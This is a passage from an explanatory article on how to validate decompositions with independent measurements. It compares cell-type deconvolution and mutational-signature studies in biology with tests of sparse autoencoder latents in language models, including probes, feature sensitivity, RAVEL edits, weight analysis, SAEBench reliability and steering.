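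The team compared deconvolution's estimates with measurements from RNAScope, a commercial form of RNA imaging, combined with immunofluorescence. One slice can carry only a few colours, so the team labelled excitatory neurons, microglia and the oligodendrocyte family on one slice, and inhibitory neurons, astrocytes and endothelial cells on another. A program then classified about 40,000 cells per slice. The slices are fragile, and three microscopy experts rejected those with tears, folds or poor staining. About 60% passed, leaving 12 slices with one set of labels and 13 with the other.

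The six methods in the comparison had each been among the best in at least one earlier benchmark. Three of them, CIBERSORTx, BayesPrism and DWLS, also did well on the mixtures of known composition described earlier. Here is how all six did on the cortex, with 151 marker genes that the team had selected:

| Method | Correlation with imaging | RMSE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bisque | 0.538 | 14.1 |
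| hspe | 0.532 | 14.3 |
| CIBERSORTx | 0.49 | 15.4 |
| MuSiC | 0.051 | 20.0 |
| BayesPrism | 0.009 | 15.9 |
| DWLS | 0.000 | 22.8 |

Even the best of these results is weak. The correlation pools all six cell types, so a method can score higher just by estimating that excitatory neurons are common and microglia are rare. In the images, the median shares ranged from 3% for microglia to 23% for excitatory neurons. Reporting those medians for every sample, without using the RNA, would give a correlation of about 0.8 if each type's true share varied by 5 percentage points between samples. The correlation would fall to Bisque's level only if the shares varied by about 10 points, which is as large as the average share. However, nobody would know the medians without the images.

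Part of the RMSE comes from how the tissue was measured. The six median shares add up to only 62%, because many nuclei carried none of the labels. Deconvolution, however, divides the whole sample among the types in its reference, so its estimates add up to 100%. They must therefore be too high by about 6 percentage points per type on average, however good the method is. This affects the correlation much less, because multiplying every share by the same factor doesn't change it.

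The three scores near zero depend on the settings too. BayesPrism improved substantially when given all the genes instead of the 151 markers, and MuSiC did better with markers chosen by a more common procedure. For hspe, the correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.596 depending on the genes. Bisque's correlation hardly changed with the choice of genes, but it ranged from 0.479 to 0.683 across the six ways of preparing the RNA. Without images, a biologist can't tell which of these settings is best for a given tissue.

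Bisque's performance was no longer steady when the team changed the reference. With nuclei from another study of the same brain region, which had only three donors and relatively more oligodendrocytes, Bisque's correlation fell from 0.538 to 0.179 because it now overestimated oligodendrocytes. The score for hspe dropped only slightly. Bisque did about as well as before with a larger outside reference, which had 48 donors and a mix of cell types similar to the original.

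To find out why, Huuki-Myers and colleagues drew random subsets of the matched reference with equal numbers of nuclei from every cell type. This changed the cell-type proportions but kept expression profiles from the same tissue blocks. Averaged over 1,000 subsets, Bisque's estimates had a correlation of −0.018 with the image-based measurements, compared with 0.465 for hspe. Bisque's earlier estimates had apparently depended heavily on the proportions in the reference. That works if the reference comes from similar tissue and keeps its cells in roughly the right proportions, but it may not work for finding out whether a disease has changed those proportions.

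### When the yardsticks disagree

Nuclei from the same blocks had been both imaged and sequenced, so Huuki-Myers and colleagues could compare the two counts directly, without deconvolution. Across samples, the correlation was 0.813 for inhibitory neurons and −0.414 for endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels. Only 11 samples had both measurements for these two types, and with so few, unrelated quantities often have correlations as far from zero as −0.414. The endothelial result therefore shows no visible agreement between the counts, but it is not good evidence that one rises when the other falls.

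The sequencing data also showed fewer astrocytes and more oligodendrocytes than the images did. Either assay could be wrong, because astrocytes are star-shaped and hard to outline in an image, while sequencing loses nuclei during sorting and quality control. Most of the deconvolution methods differed from the images in the same two ways. The team thinks some of the inaccuracy came from the reference, since certain methods tend to reproduce its proportions. Every method improved when the team left astrocytes out of the scoring.

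This limits what either count can establish. Even a perfect method will have a low correlation with a count that is only loosely related to the truth. Switching to the sequencing count would not help, because the same nuclei supplied the reference. Bisque's estimates correlated more strongly with that count (0.743) than with the images (0.538), but a method that relies on the composition of its reference would score well there anyway.

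The slices were also close together but not identical. The team cut thin slices for imaging, then about a millimetre of tissue for single-nucleus sequencing, and then the slices for bulk RNA. The cortex is layered, with white matter underneath, so its composition may change over that distance, and some of the disagreement could be a real difference between the two pieces of brain.

### Share of RNA and share of cells

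Imaging counts nuclei, while bulk sequencing measures RNA. The resulting difference in cell-type proportions, already visible in the toy blood sample, can be large in the brain because neurons are larger than most other brain cells and more active in making RNA. For example, if a piece of tissue had 30 neurons and 70 glia, the brain's supporting cells, and each neuron contained three times as much RNA as a glial cell, the neurons would supply 30 × 3 = 90 units of RNA and the glia 70, where one unit is the RNA in one glial cell. Neurons would then account for 90/160, or 56%, of the RNA. Even without errors in either method, deconvolution with rescaled profiles would give 56% neurons and counting nuclei would give 30%.

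If the amount of RNA per cell is known, the conversion is simple:

share of cells of type k = (rₖ/sₖ) / Σ(rⱼ/sⱼ)

Here rₖ is the type's share of the RNA and sₖ is the amount of RNA in one of its cells. In the example, rₖ/sₖ is 0.5625/3 = 0.1875 for neurons and 0.4375/1 = 0.4375 for glia. Dividing each by their sum, 0.625, recovers the 30% and 70%. The review of cell sizes builds the same correction into the model by multiplying each column of the reference by the size of its cell type before solving for the proportions. An error in the sizes carries over to the result. If the laboratory believed that neurons had only twice as much RNA as glia, the formula would return 39% neurons.

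With two cell types, the mismatch doesn't change how samples rank by their proportion of neurons. Tissue with 20% neurons gets 43% of its RNA from them, and tissue with 40% gets 67%, so a biologist who only ranks patients by their neurons may never notice the mismatch. Within one sample, though, it can change which cell type appears more common. In the example, neurons appear to be the majority when they are fewer than a third of the cells. A correlation pooled over cell types is sensitive to this kind of error.

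MuSiC has a setting for cell size, and Huuki-Myers and colleagues tried three measures of it from their images. These were the area of the nucleus, the number of RNA molecules from AKT3 (a gene whose expression tracks a cell's total RNA), and the product of the two. Nuclear area worked best and raised MuSiC's correlation from 0.051 to 0.36.

The gain was consistent across RNA preparation methods, which suggests that cell size was part of the problem. Oddly, nuclear area worked better than AKT3, which the team had included because it should track total RNA. The sizes also came from the same images as the measurements used for scoring, and the team chose the best-scoring of three options, so 0.36 may somewhat overstate how well the correction works. Even with the correction, MuSiC scored well below Bisque and hspe, which received no cell sizes. Bisque may have avoided some of the problem because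 its estimates stay close to the proportions in its reference, which already come from counting nuclei.

An assay can thus be fully independent of a method and still measure a different quantity. Independence protects against shared errors, but a biologist also has to establish that both numbers refer to the same thing. Otherwise, the biologist may reject a method for its low correlation with the assay even though it solved its own problem correctly. A researcher who checks an SAE's latents against human labels of a text could make the same mistake, since the labels describe the text while the latents describe the model's activations.

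### Mutational signatures

All the methods in these two benchmarks relied on reference profiles or known marker genes. The best independent test of a reference-free decomposition in biology comes from cancer genetics, where researchers apply NMF to mutations instead of gene expression.

Different causes of DNA damage leave different patterns of mutations. A single-letter change in DNA can be one of six types, with any of four letters before it and any of four after it, which makes 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 categories. Researchers count each tumour's mutations in each category and arrange the counts as a matrix with one column per tumour. NMF then splits this matrix into mutational signatures, each a characteristic distribution over the 96 categories, and the number of mutations each signature contributed to each tumour. Researchers compare a tumour's real and reconstructed counts by cosine similarity,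 which is a measure of fit and has the weaknesses of all such measures. According to *Investigating the origins of the mutational signatures in cancer* (Boysen, Alexandrov and colleagues, 2025), the similarity should ideally be at least 0.90 for them to regard the tumour as well explained.

Researchers first linked mutational signatures to causes through patients' histories. SBS4 is more common in smokers' lung cancers than in those of people who never smoked, and the number of SBS4 mutations rises with the amount smoked. Several groups of patients show the same relationship. This is good evidence, but Zou, Owusu and colleagues point out in *Validating the concept of mutational signatures with isogenic cell models* (2018) that nobody controls what a patient is exposed to over a lifetime, so data from tumours can only show associations.

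Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*, therefore produced the mutations themselves. They exposed a line of human stem cells to 79 known or suspected causes of cancer (77 chemicals and drugs and two kinds of radiation) for up to 24 hours, usually at a dose that killed about half the cells. They also tested 28 of the chemicals with enzymes from rodent liver, because many such substances damage DNA only after the body has converted them. They then grew colonies from single surviving cells, so that all the cells in a colony shared their ancestor's mutations, and sequenced the genomes of 324 colonies.

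Untreated cells also collect mutations in a dish, about 245 single-letter changes per genome in this experiment. The team subtracted this background pattern and accepted a signature only if the treated cells had significantly more mutations than the controls, in a clearly different pattern. They marked signatures that varied between colonies as less certain. The experiment applies one cause at a time to cells with the same genome and does not use NMF, which has to infer signatures from tumours where many processes overlap. An error in the algorithm therefore cannot easily explain agreement between the two methods.

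Of the 79 agents, 41 produced single-letter signatures. Some agents were tested under more than one condition, so there were 53 signatures in all. The clearest matches with tumours came from eight agents, which represent three known causes of cancer. Aristolochic acid I, a plant toxin, reproduced the signature of urinary-tract cancers in exposed patients with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Simulated sunlight matched the signature of skin cancers at 0.94. Six compounds of the kind found in tobacco smoke, including benzo[a]pyrene, matched the smoking signature of lung cancer at 0.84 to 0.95.

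These cosines are weaker evidence than the same values would be for an SAE. Counts cannot be negative, so even unrelated patterns overlap, and two lists of 96 random positive numbers from an exponential distribution have an average cosine of about 0.5. In the experiment, some chemically unrelated agents produced patterns with cosines as high as 0.95 or 0.96. A cosine of 0.99 is still strong evidence, but a pattern that matches at 0.84 could have another cause.

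Later exposure experiments show that a match to a known signature does not always identify the exposure. In *Coal Tar-Based Driveway Sealant Extract Induces Mutations*, the analysis attributed 88.5% of the liver mutations in mice given a coal-tar sealant extract to SBS4, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 for the reconstruction. The mice had not smoked, but coal tar and tobacco smoke contain the same family of compounds, so the signature is real but its usual label, "tobacco smoking", is too narrow. The result for 4-nitroquinoline 1-oxide, a laboratory chemical, is harder to interpret. In *Adverse Outcome Pathway‐Informed Integrated Testing to Identify Chemicals Causing Genotoxicity*, the analysis assigned about half of the chemical's mutation pattern to SBS4 at the two higher doses and none at the lowest. Such an analysis can only divide mutations among the signatures in its catalogue, so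 it assigns a new pattern to the most similar ones, much as deconvolution assigns the signal of a missing cell type to the types that remain in the reference. Kucab and colleagues warned that this could suggest exposures that never happened, with legal consequences for employers.

A known cause can also fail to reproduce its supposed signature. Temozolomide, a drug for brain tumours, did not produce the pattern found in patients treated with it. Kucab and colleagues think DNA repair may explain this, since stem cells may fix some kinds of damage better than others. *Mutational signatures are jointly shaped by DNA damage and repair* reports on 2,717 genomes from normal worms and 53 strains with defective DNA repair, after exposure to 11 agents. In 41% of the experiments, combining an agent with a repair defect changed the number or pattern of mutations. Even a signature that NMF has extracted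 correctly can therefore be the joint result of damage and the cell's way of repairing it, rather than the effect of a single cause. Carrasco and Dreij (2026), in *Integrating liquid biopsy and mutational signatures to advance precision oncology*, report that more than half of the worm signatures had a cosine below 0.8 with their human counterparts.

Researchers can also alter DNA repair. Zou and colleagues recreated signatures in cells that were genetically identical except for a chosen defect. *Using CRISPR to understand how cancer mutations happen* (Rogers, 2021) describes how a later team used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable parts of the machinery that corrects copying errors and recorded the pattern each loss produced. COSMIC, the main public catalogue of signatures, now has a separate collection for such work, *Experimental Signatures*, which covers 140 treatments and more than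 3,900 samples from five species.

Even so, Boysen and colleagues count 146 signatures in the catalogue, leaving out known and possible sequencing artefacts, and 64 of them (44%) have no known cause. Carrasco and Dreij gave the same figures a year later. In *Comprehensive repertoire of the chromosomal alteration and mutational signatures*, Everall, Tapinos and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,983 tumours and found 134 signatures, 26 of them new to COSMIC. Contrary to some earlier reports, they found no link between the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil and the signatures SBS17a and SBS17b.

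The successes are probably not a representative sample of the catalogue. Kucab and colleagues note that the signatures with well-established causes, such as sunlight, smoking and aristolochic acid, belong to agents that cause very many mutations. Tumours dominated by one such agent resemble the pure samples that make a factorization unique, so NMF should find these signatures most easily. Weak processes are harder to extract from tumours and harder to detect above the background in cultured cells. The absence of a single-letter signature for 38 agents also doesn't show that they are harmless. Earlier work had found a clear pattern in mouse cells for one of them, the chemical MNNG.

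An exposure experiment also requires a suspected cause. Researchers could test sunlight because they already had reason to blame it, but an unexplained signature does not show which chemicals to try. It may reflect a real process that nobody has thought of, a blend of several processes, or an artefact. *Geographic and age variations in mutational processes in colorectal cancer* reports 15 single-letter signatures from the COSMIC catalogue in 802 colorectal cancers. It attributes one to colibactin, a toxin made by some gut bacteria, but eight of the 15 had no known cause.

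## What can serve as an independent measurement inside a language model?

Once a laboratory has broken up a piece of tissue for one assay, it cannot use the intact tissue for another, so two assays rarely measure exactly the same cells. Researchers can, however, rerun a language model on exactly the same sentence, and they can change one activation during the computation to see how the output changes.

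An independent assay must use information that the SAE's training did not. Even exact readings of the activations do not qualify, because the SAE learned from them. Researchers have tried human labels, written descriptions, the model's behaviour after an edit, and the model's weights.

### Supervised probes

Because a probe is trained on human labels instead of to reconstruct activations sparsely, it avoids the absorption and hedging that distort SAEs. But a linear probe relies on the same assumption as an SAE, that a concept corresponds to a direction. It may also pick up anything correlated with the label. If a latent agrees with a probe, that is good evidence that the latent tracks the label, but weaker evidence that the model uses it.

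Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a place is in Manhattan. They trained two kinds of classifier from Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. The baselines, logistic regression and four other standard methods, used the activation itself. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.

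With so many SAEs available, a researcher could pick whichever did best on the test data and make SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues instead used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. When training data were plentiful and balanced, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

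The team had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a ready-made list of concepts should be most useful. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, logistic regression often generalized better.

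This gap could appear even if the latents are right, because an SAE probe uses only a few latents from an imperfect reconstruction, and "front-page headline" may not be a feature of the model. But a mismatch between labels and features cannot fully explain the gap, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same gap on synthetic activations, where every label was a true feature.

The choice of baseline matters too. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels first described their project in a post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative". For example, combining latent values from several tokens had improved the SAE probes, but most of that advantage disappeared when the baseline was an ordinary probe with an attention mechanism.

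Later work supports this. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's original probing test, which uses five datasets, but its improvement was only marginal on the 113 datasets. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* that such evaluations mostly use clean labels and test data that resemble the training data, and so may underestimate how well SAEs work in real use. Kantamneni and colleagues did test noisy labels and shifted data, but they flipped labels at random and had only eight shifted datasets, so the objection still partly applies.

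### Automated explanations and what they miss

Researchers score a language model's description of a latent by having a second model use the description to predict which new texts will activate the latent. A high score means that the latent's activity is easy to describe, but not that the latent is a feature of the model being studied.

The test is also weak at finding gaps, where a latent fails to activate on text that fits its description. The "starts with S" latent that failed to activate on "short" could still get a good score, because nearly all the texts that activate it fit the description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for these gaps directly. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a latent, without a description, and asked it for ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

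In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had an explanation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were at fault, people compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of real examples. The failures therefore came mostly from the latents.

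Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and the decline appeared in all seven SAE designs that the team tested. Absorption, which also worsens with width, would produce this pattern.

These figures are probably optimistic for a safety audit. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were active too rarely to supply 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that often stopped responding when the example text was shortened. This left only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled from the widest SAE. The new texts are also designed to resemble the old ones. If a latent responded to deception in spy novels but not in business emails, all its examples would come from spy novels, and the new texts would resemble spy novels too. The latent could then score perfectly on sensitivity and still miss most deception.

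### Latents that seem to track reasoning

Abstract concepts are harder to test because they usually come with characteristic words. For instance, text in which a model reasons step by step is full of phrases like "let me" and "wait". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether supposed reasoning latents respond to the reasoning or to the words.

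They selected candidates in the usual way, taking the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. For each latent, they then inserted into the web text a few of the tokens that activate it most strongly. This raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the model, layer and dataset. These figures include effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and use each latent's strongest response across several ways of inserting the tokens. Effects were large, at least 0.8 standard deviations, in 23% to 66% of the candidates.

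Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the remaining latents. For each latent, the model generated a hypothesis about what activated it, then wrote text that fitted the hypothesis but contained no reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated the latent most strongly. The latents activated on phrases such as "The problem asks" in text without reasoning, and barely activated on reasoning expressed in other words. None of the 248 met the team's definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

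That definition is strict, and Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each latent. The failure of every candidate would be easier to interpret if a latent of known meaning had passed the same test. The results also don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many latents. Still, they show that being much more active on one kind of text than another is not enough to justify labeling a latent "reasoning".

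Ma and colleagues also explain why a sparsity penalty might favour such cues. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue of strength 1 along one direction. The reasoning itself also has a total strength of about 1, but it varies between passages and is spread over 100 directions, so its typical strength along each is 0.1. With a penalty of λ = 0.2, as in the first section's example, the SAE subtracts 0.1 from the size of every value and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps 0.9 of its strength, or 81% of its squared strength. The reasoning keeps only about 15% of its squared strength, or about 1% if it is spread over 400 directions. This happens even with a perfect dictionary. The example is a simplified model of one token's code and doesn't cover how an SAE trains, but it suggests that the penalty discards most of the reasoning signal, which is the part an auditor would want.

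### Editing the model

Probes and explanations only observe a model, but RAVEL, a test in SAEBench, edits its activations. To change the country a model associates with Paris, a researcher encodes the activation at "Paris" with the SAE, replaces some of the latent values with those from "Tokyo", and puts the decoded result back into the model. If the edit is correct, the model's output will place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The cause score measures whether the intended attribute changes, the isolation score measures whether the others stay the same, and the disentangle score is their average.

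The model's answers are information that the SAE did not have in training, and the edit tests the latents' directions as well as their values. But RAVEL uses labelled examples to learn which latents to swap, and it may swap many at once. A good score therefore means that some group of latents can produce the intended edit, not that any single latent stands for "country". Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs with randomly fixed components do fairly well.

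### Reading the weights

The model's weights offer another check, because an SAE is trained on activations, not on weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared latents with the weights without running any text. A model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and finally uses an unembedding matrix to score every possible next token. Multiplying a latent's encoder direction by the embeddings shows which input tokens should activate it. Multiplying its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix shows which output tokens it should promote. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the top output tokens included "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

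About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma models promoted a coherent group of tokens, though this share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose. To test whether such latents affect the tokens they are predicted to promote, they switched them off in running models and compared each with another latent that was active at the same position and had a direction of the same length. In 88% to 100% of the pairs, switching off the first latent changed the score of its top predicted token more than switching off the other did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the first latents, depending on the layer and model, and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

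Many other latents promote no recognizable group of tokens but may still be meaningful. Liu and Deng also multiplied decoder directions by the weights of the next layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens. Some latents appeared specialized for directing attention, and switching these off changed the attention pattern far more than switching off comparable latents. In Gemma 2, the number of these latents rose and fell every two layers, in step with the model's alternation between local and full attention. Llama 3.1 has no such alternation and did not show this rise and fall. The method's results therefore reflect something about the model's structure.

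However, the calculation takes the latent's direction as given, so if that direction blends two features, it will correctly predict the effect of the blend. The check with running models has the same limit, because adding any vector that points towards the output direction for "ice" will tend to raise the score for "ice".

### Can one structure produce all the agreement?

Agreement between several assays is weaker evidence if they all depend on the same assumption. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show how much can follow from one assumption. They described sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" by pairing each word with its role, for example "actor" with "subject". They then fitted a formula that gives each pair its own vector and adds the vectors.

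They used this one formula to calculate the weights of linear probes and an SAE without training either. They also used it to calculate the changes needed for activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The constructed probes largely matched the accuracy of trained ones, and the constructed SAEs reproduced an average of 96% of the variance. The effects of constructed and ordinary patching in OLMo 2 had a correlation of 0.9998 over all layers and positions.

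Zhang and McCoy see this as evidence that the formula describes the models well. It also means that when a probe, an SAE and a patching experiment agree, they may be confirming the same linear structure three times. The sentences followed a fixed template with known words and roles, so the result may not extend to ordinary text.

### Auditing the benchmark

Even a suitable assay is of little use if its result changes from one run to the next. Chanin audited six of the scores in SAEBench: RAVEL, automated explanations, the original probing test with five datasets, a newer version based on Kantamneni's 113, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). SCR is the bias-removal test that did badly on synthetic activations. TPP trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions, and switches off the latents that matter most to one probe. With a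 good SAE, this should make that probe less accurate without affecting the others.

Chanin first ran every test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If a score has a standard deviation of s between runs, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because he estimated s from only five runs, he multiplied s√2 by 2.78 to get a 95% threshold of about 3.93s. On the 113-dataset test, s was 0.002, so two SAEs have to differ by about 0.008 to be distinguishable from seed noise. For TPP at its standard setting, the threshold is about 0.04, which is larger than the SAE's score of 0.025.

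On the 35 SAEs that Chanin trained on SynthSAEBench, probing accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.49 to 0.87 with how well the latents' directions matched the true features. For TPP, the correlation was −0.03, but it rose to 0.42 when the test used features too rare to have their own latents in the SAEs, so TPP may respond to some mixing of features. For SCR, it was 0.65 at the standard setting, but ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the synthetic features were active. RAVEL, like automated explanations, cannot be checked on synthetic activations, because it needs a real language model to edit.

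Chanin also tested whether the scores can distinguish between SAEs. He trained four very different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and scored them at 28 points during training. The signal-to-noise ratio in the table is the spread between the four SAEs divided by the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The last column comes from another check, in which he shuffled a trained SAE's decoder so that every latent had the wrong direction.

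| Score | Value on one SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true directions | Signal-to-noise ratio | Drops when directions are shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.80 | 0.008 | not tested separately | 5–7 | no |
| Probing, 5 datasets | 0.85 | 0.012 | 0.49 to 0.87 | 1.8–4.2 | no |
| Automated explanations | 0.84 | 0.016 | cannot be tested | 1.8 | no |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.71 | 0.004 | cannot be tested | 2.6 | yes |
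| SCR, 10 latents | 0.17 | 0.031 | 0.65 | 3.5–3.9 | yes |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | about 0.04 | −0.03 | 1.1–1.6 | yes |

SCR and TPP scores also fell during training when the tests switched off 500 latents instead of 10, so a barely trained SAE would look better than a finished one. SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even at its standard setting. Chanin's advice to stop using SCR therefore extends to TPP.

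He found the 113-dataset probing test the most reliable, which he credits to its many datasets and more careful fitting of the probes. But even this test did not separate similar SAEs well. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single setting, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants by more than chance would: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of the 113-dataset test and RAVEL's disentangle score. On several of the others, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, a different variant scored best with each seed.

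A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Reconstruction error separated the four very different SAEs better than any other score, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 14, but synthetic tests have shown that it is a poor guide to whether an SAE has recovered the true features. The probing tests are also limited, because they use only the latents' values. Shuffling the directions left the 113-dataset score unchanged at 0.881, while RAVEL's disentangle score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Researchers can therefore rely on probing to tell when a concept is present, but they also need a test of directions if they plan to edit the model.

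RAVEL is the best available candidate for an independent measurement inside a language model, but it has limitations. Its cause and isolation scores are each noisy, with standard deviations of about 0.02 between runs, and their average is steady only because one score tends to rise when the other falls. SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only for Gemma 2 2B.

### Does a causal effect make a latent a unit of the model?

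Many researchers treat steering as the strongest evidence for a latent. They add its direction to the model's activations and check whether the output changes as they would expect from its label. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, reports that strengthening or suppressing "helpful" and "harmful" latents changed a model's answers as expected. It concludes that these latents encode "semantically coherent and causally effective directions".

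The second half of that conclusion follows from the experiment, but the first does not. Suppose a model has one feature that makes it refuse requests and another, at right angles to the first, that makes its language formal. A latent halfway between them has the direction (0.71, 0.71). Adding it at strength 10 increases the refusal feature by 7.1, which may be enough to make the model refuse. The steering would then succeed even though the latent is a blend, and any direction that overlaps positively with refusal would work to some extent.

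Experiments also show that a latent's label may not match its effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent two scores. The input score measures how well the latent's activity matches the tokens associated with it, and the output score measures how well its effect on generated text matches those tokens. Latents with high output scores steered the model well, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) therefore compares each latent with random directions of matching geometry, to separate the effect of the direction from the effect of making a large change to the model's activations. It also steers several latents together, because others can compensate when only one changes.

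A weak effect is also inconclusive, because switching off one latent may change little if a feature is split over several. *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers steering for this reason, but acknowledges that steering takes the model outside its normal operation. A latent's effect can also depend on the context. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a latent can make a coherent contribution without pushing the output in the same direction every time.

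Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested edits that stay within a latent's natural range. They studied a published latent in Gemma 2 2B that is more active when a question names a person, film or place that the model does not know. Steering with this latent, at about twice the size of the activation, made the model decline to answer 79% of such questions, up from 33%.

That experiment intervened at every token from the name to the end of the prompt. Che and Li then set the latent's value at only one token. A value near the top of its natural range raised the share of declined questions by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The much higher value that steering produces raised it by 12 points. Most of the effect therefore depended on values the latent never takes in ordinary use.

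A second published latent is more active for names the model knows. Gemma answers questions about the game *Battlefield Play4Free* better when they use its full name than when they use "BFP4F", and the full name also activates the latent more. Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none.

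Che and Li also exchanged values between matched questions about known and unknown names. To install a value, they copied it from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name, and to remove one, they copied the known-name value into the unknown-name question. Each result is expressed as a share of the natural difference between the two groups of questions. They repeated the test on directions that connect the average activations of the two groups and on a set of 147 latents that helps a small model choose between singular and plural verbs.

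| What the researchers exchanged | Effect of installing | Effect of removing |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name latent, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Direction between averages, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Direction between averages, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| 147 verb latents, Pythia-70M | 95% | 95% |

None of the four results for single latents differed reliably from zero. The Llama direction was nearly enough to produce the behaviour, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because the model holds the same information elsewhere or because later layers compensate. The verb latents did well on both tests, so the method can detect a strong effect.

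Exchanging a latent's natural values between prompts is a stricter test of a blend than steering. Suppose two prompts differ by 1 in the refusal feature and not at all in formality. The blended latent's value then differs by 0.71. Copying that value along the latent's direction changes refusal by 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. If the behaviour responds in proportion, the exchange transfers only half the difference, whereas strong steering could look completely successful.

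But the advantage disappears when researchers exchange a whole set of latents. If the SAE has a second blend with the direction (0.71, −0.71), its value also differs by 0.71, and the two contributions add up to (1, 0), so exchanging both wrong latents transfers the entire original difference. The result for the 147 verb latents is therefore strong evidence that the set carries the information the model uses, but it cannot show that the individual latents are the model's own units.

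## Would a meaningless decomposition pass the same tests?

A null control is a deliberately meaningless decomposition that researchers put through the same tests as the real one. Suppose an SAE gets an interpretability score of 0.88. If a decomposition made partly of random numbers gets 0.50, the SAE has found something that chance does not provide, but if the partly random one gets 0.87, the SAE's score is almost worthless as evidence. Biologists have used the same idea to check whether the cell types that a program reports are in the sample.

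### Scrambled samples and absent cell types

If CIBERSORT is given a muscle sample and a reference made of immune cells, it will still divide the whole sample among the immune cells. In the program's patent application, *Methods and Systems for Determining Proportions of Distinct Cell Subsets*, Newman and Alizadeh (2016) criticize earlier methods for having no significance test to warn of this.

CIBERSORT tests the null hypothesis that a sample contains none of the cell types in the reference. The standard reference covers 22 types of immune cell and 547 genes. CIBERSORT first deconvolves the sample and calculates the correlation between the measured and the reconstructed expression of those genes. It then does the same for 500 scrambled versions of the sample, each made by replacing the 547 readings with readings drawn at random from all the genes in that sample. The p-value is the share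 of scrambled versions whose correlation is at least as high as the real sample's.

Newman and Alizadeh checked the test on 3,061 expression profiles, 1,543 from samples with at least one of the 22 immune cell types and 1,518 from samples with none. At a p-value cutoff of about 0.01, the test accepted at least 94% of the samples with immune cells and rejected at least 95% of the others.

Chen, Khodadoust and colleagues (2018) explain in *Profiling tumor infiltrating immune cells with CIBERSORT* that the p-value applies to the whole sample. They recommend a threshold of 0.05 and at least 100 scrambled versions. A low p-value is good evidence that some of the listed cell types are present, but it doesn't show which ones, or that the estimated proportions are right. The wrong profiles in the second section's two-gene example reconstructed both samples perfectly, so they would do as well as the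 right ones in any test based on fit.

A high p-value is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues warn that samples measured by RNA sequencing fail the test more often, largely because the standard reference comes from microarrays, an older technology with a different range of readings. In *Associating transcriptomics data with inflammatory markers to understand tumour microenvironment*, a study of liver cancer, only 48 of the 511 samples in one dataset passed the test.

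To test for one cell type, biologists need a null that contains all the others. The *xCell* paper describes how to make one. For CD8 T cells, the program mixes all the cell types except CD8 T cells and their subtypes in random proportions, then adds noise. It scores many of these mixtures for CD8 T cells and fits a curve to the scores. The p-value for a real sample is the chance that a mixture without CD8 T cells would score at least as high. This null is a much stricter test than scrambled genes, because it includes the closely related cell types that cause spillover.

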